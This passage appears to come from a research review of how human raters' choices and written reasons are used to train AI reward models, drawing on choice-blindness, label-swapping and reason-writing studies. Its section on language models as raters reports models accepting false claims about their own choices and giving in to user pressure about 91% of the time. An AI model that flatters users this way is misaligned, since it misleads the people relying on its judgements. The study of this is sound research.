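| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
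| The answer shown | 42 | 21.0% | Praise for a list of steps found only in the shown answer |
| The answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus found only in the chosen answer |
| Neither answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Most raters who missed a swap did not invent reasons for liking the answer on the page. Among the reasons specific enough to trace, 69 matched the original choice and 42 matched the shown answer. Raters whose reasons matched their original choice may have written from memory without reading the page closely, or noticed something odd and said nothing. Eleven raters pointed out at least one swap during the task, and another nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of those nine may have worked it out only when the questions made them suspicious.

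In one of the 42 cases, the rater compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The rater chose the answer that said Venus shines like a bright star in the morning, people associated the planet with the Devil, and the association may have passed to Lucifer. The next page showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater called this information specific and accurate, and cited the comparison with the moon and the sun.

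The rater cannot have chosen the first answer because of that comparison, since the first answer does not contain it. A developer relying on the written reason would conclude that the rater wanted facts about brightness, and might train a model to supply them instead of explaining the name. But the recorded choice would still be the answer that explained the name, which the rater preferred when both answers were on the screen.

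### Wrong reasons and wrong choices

Wu argues that the swaps cast doubt on preference data in general, because they suggest that raters' preferences depend on how a developer asks for them. The previous section discussed other evidence that people form some preferences as they answer, but the swap experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The software recorded each choice before it showed the wrong answer, so the swap could not change the recorded choice. A rater can compare two answers carefully, choose the better one and then forget which of 40 unfamiliar texts contained what.

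The results cast more doubt on written reasons. In at least 42 cases the reason described an answer the rater had rejected, and a developer who did not know about the swap could not have detected this. A confident and specific reason is therefore weak evidence of what caused a choice. Ordinary rating software does not swap answers, so the results do not show that 21% of written reasons in real datasets are false.

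Several features of the experiment probably made swaps easy to miss. The page showed only the rejected answer, so raters could not compare it with the one they had chosen. Wu notes that professional rating software often keeps both answers on the screen. Raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs may also have been close, giving raters little reason to remember which answer they preferred.

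Two language models classified whether raters had noticed a swap. They counted only explicit statements that the answer was not the one the rater had chosen, so a rater who only criticised the answer counted as not having noticed. The two models agreed in every case, though they could share the same mistakes. Tracing reasons to one answer or the other takes more judgement. Four models made the first classification, which was then checked by hand. Three more models reviewed the reasons traced to the shown answer, which moved 13 cases to another category. The shares in the table are therefore less certain than the detection rate. The detection rate is also less precise than 200 cases would suggest, because the 18 detections came from only 11 people.

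### Language models told they chose the other answer

Developers who distrust the reasons human raters give might use language models as raters instead. Wu asked fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between two answers and explain their choice, then calmly and falsely told each model that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases.

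The models could read their own earlier explanations, which made the error easy to spot. When the earlier reply contained only the choice, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted it less often, and six almost always corrected it with or without the explanation.

Pressure had a much larger effect than a false claim. When a user correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and urged the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. This figure excludes two models because of a coding error. A model that gives in may still be able to identify its first choice, so this failure is different from choice blindness.

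### Swapped training labels

In a separate experiment that did not use the 50 raters' choices, Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu made versions of the HH-RLHF training set, which has 160,800 pairs, by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs, from none to half. Wu then trained a small reward model based on DeBERTa and a larger one based on Gemma on each version, and tested them on 8,552 unchanged pairs.

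Wu measured the reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, and its margin, the average difference between the two scores. Swapping labels barely changed accuracy at first, but the margin had halved by the time about 16% of labels were swapped for the small model and 33% for the larger one.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
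| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this pattern. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The best-fitting gap between their values is log(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39. If someone swaps a random share s of the labels, the share that favours A becomes

0.80 × (1 − s) + 0.20 × s

When s is 22%, about 67% of the labels still favour A, and the gap has halved to about 0.70. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, the reward model would rank answers in the same order as before, so a smaller gap does not by itself make a reward model worse.

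But swapping labels did change the rankings. With 10% of labels swapped, the small reward model ranked about 11% of pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels, and with 30% swapped, about 20%. Some of this difference would occur anyway, since two models trained on the same data do not rank every pair the same way. The reward model also relied more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

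Wu had each reward model select its highest-scoring answer from up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and used the reward model trained on the original labels as the standard. The benefit over a random pick shrank as the share of swapped labels rose. It inevitably disappeared at 50%, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which answer is better. Every reward model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, which could mislead a developer who looked only at those scores. This rise was also inevitable, since the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest in any smaller group of them.

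The damage depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal nearly vanished, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu argues that this makes choice blindness more worrying, because people should be most prone to it when they have only a weak preference. But the evidence for that comes from the language models, and the human experiment did not measure how strongly raters preferred each answer.

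The link between the two experiments is the idea that people who do not remember their choices may also have made them unreliably. Neither experiment measures how often that happens. Raters missed 91% of swaps, but that figure is not an error rate for labels, so it cannot be compared with the 16% and 33% at which the margins halved.

Repeated choices give a better estimate of the error rate. If people have stable preferences and make independent errors, the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies that about 20% of choices are errors. Wu's margins halved within a range of swap rates that includes 20%, but those swaps were added to errors of this kind that HH-RLHF must already have contained. A real dataset with 20% errors is therefore closer to Wu's original data than to the version with 20% of labels swapped.

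### Recovering reasons from choices

If people cannot reliably report what influenced them, a developer can look for patterns in their choices instead. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) do this in *What's in My Human Feedback?* without deciding in advance which features to look for. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to any one pair.

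A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, another model uses it to mark which answer in each of 300 other pairs has more of the feature. The researchers keep only features for which these marks match the autoencoder's values significantly better than chance. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the probability that raters choose an answer:

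P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the curve used in the Bradley-Terry model, z is the difference in the feature and ℓ is the difference in length. The weight β measures how strongly raters favour the feature when answers are equally long, and is similar to the weights estimated in the studies of clinicians and home renters.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table gives some of the effects they found.

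| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in how often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

These features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Developers can also use them to correct preferences they do not want to train on. For example, Arena users who voted against refusals often favoured toxic answers, and relabelling those examples raised a model's score on a safety test by 37% without making it worse overall.

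The Community Alignment dataset includes some written reasons, which Movva and colleagues used as a check. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the rater's reason matched any of the roughly four features on which the two answers differed. It found a match for 60.4% of the reasons, compared with 33.3% when it was given four features that did not apply to the pair. The researchers had expected a weaker result because written reasons are often brief and people struggle to describe their reasoning.

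The match shows that raters often mention real differences between the answers, but those differences may not have caused their choices. Someone who made up a reason while looking at both answers would also mention a real difference. A stricter test would use each rater's choices to estimate how much weight they give each feature, then check whether their written reasons name the features with the most weight.

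Movva and colleagues point out that recovered features may not be causes either. If answers with headings also tend to be better organised, raters may care only about the organisation. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because the lists of numbers are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The method also finds only features of the text. If raters favoured whichever answer was on the right, as the shoppers did with the stockings, the analyst would detect this only by adding the answer's position to the formula.

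## Jams and posters: how explaining a preference can change it

In the swap experiment with AI answers, the software recorded each choice before it asked for a reason, so a wrong reason could not affect the choice. If a developer asks for the reason first, the request may change which answer the rater prefers. The rater could then accurately report why they chose an answer, even though they would have chosen differently without being asked. Most of the evidence for this change in preference comes from things people like or dislike without much thought, such as jam, art and faces.

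### Jams and college courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' opinions of strawberry jams with those of trained experts. The students tasted five jams chosen to span the experts' quality ratings. Half of them then wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their major. All the students then rated the jams.

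The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who had written about their major and 0.11 for those who had written about the jams. If we turned the ratings into binary preferences, the first group would agree with the experts on roughly 70% of pairs and the second on roughly 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

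The same article points out some weaknesses. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they had to explain tastes they were already forgetting. Five students in an early version of the experiment wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings matched the experts' more closely, though five people are too few to be conclusive. Raters who can reread both AI answers while they write would have less trouble remembering what they are explaining. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just written, to look consistent.

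In the second study, 243 students read about nine psychology courses they could take. One group only read the information, a second wrote down reasons for and against taking each course, and a third rated how much each piece of information made them want to take the course. The "experts" this time were students who had already taken the courses. Wilson and Schooler report that writing reasons and rating the information both led to choices that matched expert opinion less well. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a reader's summary of the paper, the effect was stronger in the group that rated the information. The group that wrote reasons did not rate the courses significantly differently from the group that only read, but its members were less likely to register for the best ones.

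Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that writing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, while rating every detail can make the options look more alike. AI answers could also look more alike to raters who fill in a checklist before comparing them. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, scored each answer and answered yes-or-no questions about it before they ranked anything. But a developer's checklist normally covers only features the developer considers important, whereas the students had to weigh everything they were given.

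### Posters three weeks later

People who disagree with experts about jam may simply like different jams, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used people's own later opinions as the standard. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters and then chose one to take home.

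The researchers tried to reduce social pressure. They told the women that nobody would collect their reasons, and the experimenter put the pages in a bin, although the researchers later analysed them. Each woman chose her poster alone from rolls that showed only the blank side, so the experimenter could not see her choice. These precautions make it harder to explain the results by saying that the women were trying to look consistent.

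| Measure | No reasons | After writing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the two art posters, from 1 to 9 | 7.05 | 6.05 |
| Average rating of the three humorous posters | 3.88 | 5.46 |
| Took home an art poster | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Later satisfaction, in standardised units | 0.26 | −0.26 |

A different experimenter phoned the women to measure their satisfaction, in most cases about 25 days later, and reached 40 of them. The experimenter asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. Women who had written reasons were significantly less satisfied, although at the start they had rated their chosen poster at least as highly as the other women had rated theirs.

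Wilson and colleagues suggest that writing reasons changed the women's preferences temporarily, and that at home they stopped analysing the poster and judged it in their usual way again. The least satisfied women were those who had written reasons and taken a humorous poster, as this explanation predicts, but there were only six of them. Women who had written reasons and still taken an art poster were also less satisfied than other women with art posters (−0.10 compared with 0.23). The explanation does not predict this, because they had presumably made the choice they would have made anyway. The groups are small and were formed by the women's own choices, so the pattern may be chance.

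People who use an AI system are like the women at home with their posters, in that they usually judge an answer without explaining why. If writing reasons changes raters' preferences only while they are writing, choices made without reasons should better predict what users will like.

### How the preference changes

Wilson and colleagues propose that the change begins with a reaction people cannot fully explain. Asked for reasons, they mention features that come to mind easily, are easy to put into words and sound like plausible causes. Sometimes these features imply a different opinion from the original reaction. People then adopt that opinion, giving more weight to the features they named and less to the others.

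The women's written reasons are consistent with this account. They gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although women who wrote no reasons clearly disliked those posters. For the art posters, the averages were closer, at 1.59 reasons for liking and 1.20 for disliking. It is apparently easier to explain what is good about a humorous poster than about an art poster. An assistant judged how much liking each woman's reasons expressed, and these judgments had an average correlation of 0.93 with her own later ratings.

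The features that come to mind may also vary between people, and from one item to the next for the same person. Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996) tested this with faces in *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*. In one experiment, people rated how much they liked 64 cartoon faces that differed in six features, such as a straight or crooked nose. Another used 60 yearbook photographs that differed along six dimensions. Half the participants thought about their reasons before each rating. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, and found that thinking about reasons made the weights more variable and less consistent.

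These results suggest two kinds of harm to AI feedback. Suppose a user asks how to tell a friend that they can't come to her wedding. Answer A has clear headings and a numbered list of steps. Answer B is a few honest, warm sentences that don't apologise too much. Many raters would prefer B but struggle to explain why, beyond saying that it sounds right.

Let A be one unit ahead on layout and B one unit ahead on tone. If P is the probability that a rater chooses B, then

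log(P / (1 − P)) = weight of tone − weight of layout

The weights below are invented for illustration.

| What the rater writes about | Weight of tone | Weight of layout | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the task asks only for a choice | 1.00 | 0.50 | 62% |
| A's clear headings | 0.50 | 1.00 | 38% |
| B's warmth | 1.25 | 0.25 | 73% |

If every rater thinks of the headings first, the majority moves from B to A, and collecting more ratings would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result. The poster study found a shift in one direction, though not a reversal. Women who wrote reasons rated the humorous posters higher and the art posters lower than the other women did, but most of them still took home an art poster. If half the raters think of the headings and half of the warmth, B wins about 55% of the time, and the gap between the answers in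 the Bradley-Terry model shrinks from 0.50 to 0.22. The data are noisier, but the right answer still tends to win. The faces experiments found this kind of inconsistency.

Developers could not detect either problem by checking whether raters' reasons match their choices. A rater who came to prefer A while writing about its headings would choose A and give the headings as the reason, and that match would make the rating look careful.

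### Who is affected and in which tasks

People who know a subject well seem to change their minds less when they give reasons. Wilson and colleagues divided the women by how many art courses they had taken. Among those who had taken fewer, the art posters' average rating was 7.39 without reasons and 5.56 with them, and the humorous posters' was 3.63 and 6.08. Among those who had taken more, the art posters' average was 6.25 without reasons and 6.50 with them, and the humorous posters' was 4.17 and 4.97. The researchers had this information for only 35 women, and the difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant. But an earlier study by Wilson and others found the same pattern in political opinions. The researchers think an expert's beliefs about a subject are mostly consistent, so whichever ones come to mind will support the original opinion.

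Knowing a subject from experience and being able to talk about it are different things, however. Leisti and Häkkinen (2017), in *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, describe a theory by Dijkstra and colleagues (2013) that separates the two:

| | Can put the criteria into words | Cannot put the criteria into words |
|---|---|---|
| **Has practical experience** | Explaining has little effect | Explaining makes judgements worse |
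| **Lacks practical experience** | Explaining improves judgements | Explaining has little effect |

Ordinary raters who judge the tone of a message probably belong in the top right cell, because they have read thousands of messages but don't have the words to describe tone. A recent graduate who checks code against principles learned in a course might belong in the bottom left cell.

The effect of explaining a judgement also depends on the task. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that reasoning explicitly made people's judgements worse on a task that depended on intuition and better on one that required analysis. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. There are few plausible reasons for liking one, and they are probably the real ones, so thinking about them should not mislead anybody. By the same reasoning, writing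 down reasons should not mislead raters checking whether an AI answer gives the right date for a battle, but it could mislead them when they judge a poem, as with the Monet.

Explaining a judgement can also have benefits. Hagafors and Brehmer (1983) and Ashton (1992) found that having to justify judgements that combine several pieces of information, such as an essay grade based on argument and style, could make people more consistent, although later experiments have not always found an improvement. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People who listed reasons for and against each answer before choosing were much better at judging how likely they were to be right. That could help developers who ask raters how sure they are, though it is a different benefit from choosing the right answer more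 often.

Leisti and Häkkinen's own experiments are closer to AI feedback because people compared pairs. They made 11 versions of a photograph that differed slightly in blur, graininess, colour and brightness. Participants chose the better picture in each of the 55 possible pairs. They then counted the cycles in each person's choices, which are contradictions like those in the combined translation rankings. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would produce about 41 cycles.

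In the first experiment, 100 students judged one photograph silently and another while explaining each choice in writing. Those who started silently produced significantly fewer cycles once they had to explain, while those who explained first did about equally well in both halves. Practice could account for part of this, so two more experiments kept the task the same for both photographs. The typical number of cycles fell from about 14 with the first photograph to 9 with the second when people explained every choice, and from about 14 to 11 when they never explained. Only the drop with explanations was statistically significant. Leisti and Häkkinen conclude that explaining helps people learn which features matter to them.

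The data do not fully support this conclusion, because the difference between the two drops is smaller than its standard error. Explaining made choices about faces less consistent, but the experiments do show that it doesn't always have this effect. Leisti and Häkkinen attribute the contrast to the pictures, which differed in only a few ways that people could easily name. A cycle count also cannot show whether people's preferences changed, because someone who started judging every picture by brightness alone would be very consistent.

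Wilson and Schooler concluded only that unexamined choices are sometimes better, though their jam study has a reputation for proving that people should trust their instincts. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made a related claim, discussed in The MIT Press Reader, that people make better complex decisions after a distraction than after careful thought. In one of their experiments, 60% of distracted participants picked the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who had thought about it. Many researchers could not reproduce this, and in a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had time to think. These failures weaken the general case against deliberation, but they do not refute the jam and poster results, since nobody in the car experiment had to write down reasons. The jam and poster studies were small, however, with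 49 and 43 participants.

### Recording the choice first

Developers who want both a choice and an explanation can ask for the choice first and prevent raters from changing it. Anand, Sankar and colleagues did this in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which evaluated seven text-to-speech systems. More than 1,900 people made over 120,000 comparisons in ten Indian languages. Raters listened to two recordings of the same sentence and chose one, or marked both as good or both as bad. The software locked this answer before showing six detailed questions about qualities such as clear pronunciation, expressiveness and background noise. The researchers chose this order to avoid overloading raters and to stop them from rationalising.

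Locking the answer prevents the detailed questions from changing which recording a rater chooses, at least for the current pair. This precaution is sensible for voices, because people may know at once which one they prefer without being able to say why.

Having raters choose before they explain does not make their explanations accurate. Raters in the AI swap experiment also chose first, and some still praised features of an answer they had rejected. Locking the choice might even make explanations less accurate, if raters who can no longer change it try to justify it. Anand and colleagues found that a program could predict the overall choice from the six detailed answers with 86.1% accuracy, in languages it had not been trained on. They take this to mean that raters use stable criteria. But the choice would also be easy to predict if raters answered the detailed questions in favour of the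 recording they had already chosen.

The protection may also wear off as a rater works through a batch. Each rater in the speech evaluation judged 150 sentences, so after the first one they knew the six questions and could listen with those in mind. They had also justified choices using the same criteria during recruitment. In Leisti and Häkkinen's first experiment, some participants typed their explanation before submitting their choice, and others chose first and explained once the pictures had disappeared. The timing made no significant difference to the number of cycles, possibly because explaining one choice affects how people make the next.

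Anand and colleagues used the same order for everyone, so their results cannot show how many choices that order protected from the effects of explaining. To find out, a developer would have to randomly assign raters to choose first or explain first, and have both groups judge the same pairs of AI outputs. A third group that gave no explanations would show whether explaining one choice affects later ones, even when raters choose before they explain.

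Locking the choice before raters explain it can also preserve mistakes that explaining would correct. A rater might prefer an answer that recommends a hot tumble dryer for a wine stain, then realise while explaining the choice that heat would set the stain. If the software does not allow a correction, the developer trains on a choice that the rater knows is wrong. The software could record a second choice after the explanation and keep both. When the two differ, the developer could check factual questions against the correct answer and, for matters of taste, ask the same rater again a few weeks later.

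## Training a reward model on raters' reasons: HelpSteer2-Preference and its successors

Raters' reasons might help a reward model learn which answers people prefer, even if the reasons are not fully accurate. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested this at the chip maker NVIDIA in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They had the same raters score answers, compare them and write reasons, then trained reward models on each kind of judgement. A model trained on the full written reasons did worse than one of the same design trained only on which answer won. In 2026, researchers found that reasons helped when used in a different way.

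### Three judgements of the same answers

Each task had a request and two answers. The requests came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose one of six graded preferences, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and wrote a reason. They could mark both answers as too poor to compare, but the researchers did not allow ties because they wanted raters to look for small differences. Most tasks went to three to five raters. The guidelines put following the request first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, but gave almost no advice on writing reasons. Since every rater had to write one, it is impossible to tell from the data whether writing reasons changed anyone's choices.

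Scores and preferences mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in helpfulness scores and the graded preference. But raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Unlike in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the same people did both tasks, so these preferences probably reflect differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

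### What the filtering hides

For each task, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar preferences, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of tasks where these three still differed by more than two points. Preferences of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, leave −1, 2 and 3, which differ by up to four points. The team then dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, including those where two raters slightly preferred one answer and the third slightly preferred the other. This left 7,118 pairs, of which they used 6,766 for training.

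| Judgements included | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All | 0.489 |
| Closest three per task, without wide disagreements | 0.843 |
| Also without near-ties | 0.878 |

Much of the rise in kappa, again weighted by the size of each disagreement, follows automatically from keeping only the three closest grades. If five people chose among the six grades by rolling a die, at least three would favour the same answer. Their grades would be within two points of each other, so no task would be dropped for wide disagreement. By our calculation, kappa for the closest three would still be above 0.8. The raw figure of 0.489 is therefore better evidence that raters agreed more than chance would predict.

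The filtering improved the reward model. The researchers' main test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 requests, each with two answers, one known to be better. One of their best models scored 93.7. The score fell to 92.7 when they kept the tasks with wide disagreements, and to 92.3 when they also used every rater's judgement instead of the closest three. But this kind of filter removes the differences in taste that Zhang and colleagues found, along with the careless ratings. RewardBench cannot measure what a reward model loses on questions of taste, because every pair in it has an accepted winner.

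### Models that score and models that explain

All the reward models started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The simplest used regression, learning to predict the raters' scores by minimising the squared error. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench when it predicted only helpfulness and 92.4 when it predicted all five qualities.

Other models learned from preferences through the Bradley-Terry formula. If d is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, and m is the strength of the preference from 1 to 3, the researchers compared three losses:

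regular loss = −log σ(d)

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(d)

The margin loss has the same form as the one Padmakumar and colleagues used, but m comes from raters' own grades. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a pair once, twice or three times in the training data. Suppose raters consider one answer much better than the other, and the model scores it one point higher. The margin loss is 2.13, a large penalty for a correct prediction, while the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead scores it three points lower, the margin loss is 6.0 and the scaled loss is 9.1.

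The regular and margin losses both scored 91.5 and the scaled loss 92.7, so the grades carried useful information, but only the scaled loss benefited from it. Starting from the regression model instead of plain Llama raised the scaled version to 93.7. Moving the model's weights further in the direction that this second stage of training had moved them brought it to 94.1, the highest score among more than 140 models on the public RewardBench list in October 2024. When the researchers trained the second stage on preferences derived from scores instead, the model reached only 92.9, no better than the regression model alone, so direct comparisons evidently contained information that the scores did not.

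In the remaining design, the model reads both answers, writes a reason and then names the better answer. It learns by predicting the raters' text word by word. The researchers arranged every reason so that the explanation came first and a sentence such as "Response 1 is better than Response 2" came last. They trained on up to three reasons per task and added a copy of each example with the two answers swapped. The table shows the results of leaving out parts of this data.

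| Training data | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasons | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| One reason per task | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| No swapped copies | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| Only the sentence stating the preference | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Only the name of the winner | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
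| Best model that outputs a single number | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Training on reasons explains only part of the gap between 88.1 and 94.1, because the best model also learned from scores and grades. The regular Bradley-Terry model, which learned only from the winners, scored 91.5. Having a model read both answers and name the winner in text therefore lowered the score by about 1.5 points, and training it to write reasons lowered it by another 1.9.

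Most of that 1.9-point loss came from maths and code, and without them the average gap is 0.6 points. The raters had judged general requests, so their reasons may have taught the model little about checking a calculation or a program. In the harder chat category, where the model has to distinguish a great answer from a good one, training on reasons gave a higher score than training on winners alone. For each model, the researchers reported the saved version that did best on RewardBench, so gaps of about a point could be due to chance.

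### Why the reasons did not help

Raters who agree on the winner may write very different reasons. In the wine example, two people might both prefer A to C, one because A is shorter and the other because C's chemistry is irrelevant. A model trained to predict one rater's words is penalised for giving the other's equally good reason. If this was a problem, training on several reasons per task should help. It did, mostly in harder chat, but it also added training text, so the variety of reasons may not have caused the improvement.

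The length of the reasons may also have mattered. They averaged about 100 words, and ordinary word-by-word training weights every word equally, so the model learned mostly about phrasing and very little about which response the rater preferred. Cutting each reason down to the sentence stating the preference raised the score only from 88.1 to 88.4, which suggests that length doesn't explain the whole loss. However, about half of those sentences contained "because", so many still included a short reason.

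Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively by inferring the reasons itself than by copying people's explanations. The results are consistent with this, and Movva and colleagues showed that people's choices alone reveal many of the features they favour. But the experiment did not examine what the model trained only on which answer won had learned, so it cannot confirm Wang and colleagues' explanation.

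The reasons might show whether raters left out things that influenced them. The researchers had a language model check which subjects each reason covered.

| Subject | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |
| Style, such as being friendly, funny or persuasive | 5.9% |
| Matching the user's style or opinions | 1.4% |

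Earlier research had found that style and agreement with the user strongly influence people's judgements. The researchers take the low share of reasons mentioning either one as a sign that raters followed the advice to concentrate on substance. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, raters may instead have been influenced by style or flattery but named only the criteria they thought should matter. Raters had also just scored the five qualities that their reasons mentioned most often, so those qualities were already on their minds.

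Finally, writing a good comparison may be hard to learn from about 6,600 tasks. The researchers warn that a larger dataset, another subject or more structured reasons could change the conclusion.

These results measure how useful reasons were for one method of training, and give little evidence of whether they were the raters' real reasons. A reason can help even if it did not cause the choice. A rater who preferred answer A for its tidy layout, but wrote that the hot dryer recommended in D would set the stain, has still identified a real fault that a reward model should learn to detect. The model would learn almost nothing from an honest reason like "it just sounded better".

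### Shorter reasons from specialists

NVIDIA followed this with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset more than four times as large. It contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA also collected written feedback and edits for the same requests. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and code went to people who had worked as software engineers.

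The new guidelines were much stricter about reasons, which had to be 10 to 50 words long, open with a set phrase stating the rater's preference, and avoid vague remarks and the first person. The average length of a reason fell from 483 characters to 215. Kappa was 0.890, but the researchers calculated it after the same kind of filtering, so it is hard to tell how much the raters had improved. The guidelines also said that a preference should follow from the difference in helpfulness scores, and that raters who saw a tie should slightly prefer the shorter answer. Such rules can make raters agree more without making them better at judging answers.

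This time the researchers trained models to reason in text before scoring the answers, instead of training them on the raters' written reasons. They rewarded the models for matching the raters' scores and preferences, whatever reasoning the models used. They tested them on RM-Bench, which includes pairs that differ only by a small inserted error, and on JudgeBench, which compares correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions. The best of these models scored 84.2 and 75.1 on the two tests, compared with 82.4 and 73.7 for the best Bradley-Terry models. The comparison is not exact, because the two kinds started from different language models. The method also failed with an ordinary Llama model and worked only with one already trained to reason. Still, the results show that writing out reasoning before scoring need not make a reward model worse.

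### Checking models' reasons against raters' reasons

A reward model trained only to pick the right winner may do so for bad reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a study from Alibaba and two Chinese universities, used the HelpSteer3 reasons to measure this. They sampled 250 comparisons from each of four subject areas and had GPT-5 split the raters' reasons into separate points, leaving out vague ones. They kept only comparisons with three to seven points. Each model they tested then chose a winner and listed five reasons. Another model matched these to the raters' points, with each reason allowed to match only one point. The result, which they call rationale consistency, is

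rationale consistency = average of (points matched / points raters made)

One request asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The raters made four points: the first answer left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and the second didn't mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred the second answer, but o3 matched three of the raters' points and o3-mini matched none. o3-mini praised the second answer's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

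The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. The natural comparison is how well one rater's reasons match another's, because two people who agree on a winner would not make all the same points. Models are also limited to five reasons, so they cannot match every point in a list of seven.

The researchers then trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with a reward that depended on both the winner and the reasons:

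reward = (1 if the winner is correct, otherwise 0) × (how well the reasons match the raters')

The second part was higher when matching reasons came early in the list. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward based only on the correct winner.

| Model and test | Rewarded for the winner | Rewarded for the winner and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
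| Qwen3-30B, RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |

This is good evidence that people's written reasons can improve a reward model, since only the reward differed between the two columns. It also conflicts with the 2024 result, and several changes could explain the difference. The new models only had to raise the same points as the written reasons, in any wording. The reasons were also cleaner, and the models could already reason. The reward still had to include choosing the correct winner. When the researchers rewarded only matching reasons, the model named winners that contradicted its own reasoning. Training a model to imitate the cleaned reasons word for word would show how much of the improvement came from the cleaning.

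Rewarding only the winner made the models' reasons worse. It lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with the winner-only reward and fell to almost zero with the combined one. In creative writing judged by a separate group of raters, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues used each version of the reward model to train another language model, the combined reward still led to a higher creative-writing score, 69.1 compared with 62.0 for the winner-only reward.

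### Reasons written by other models

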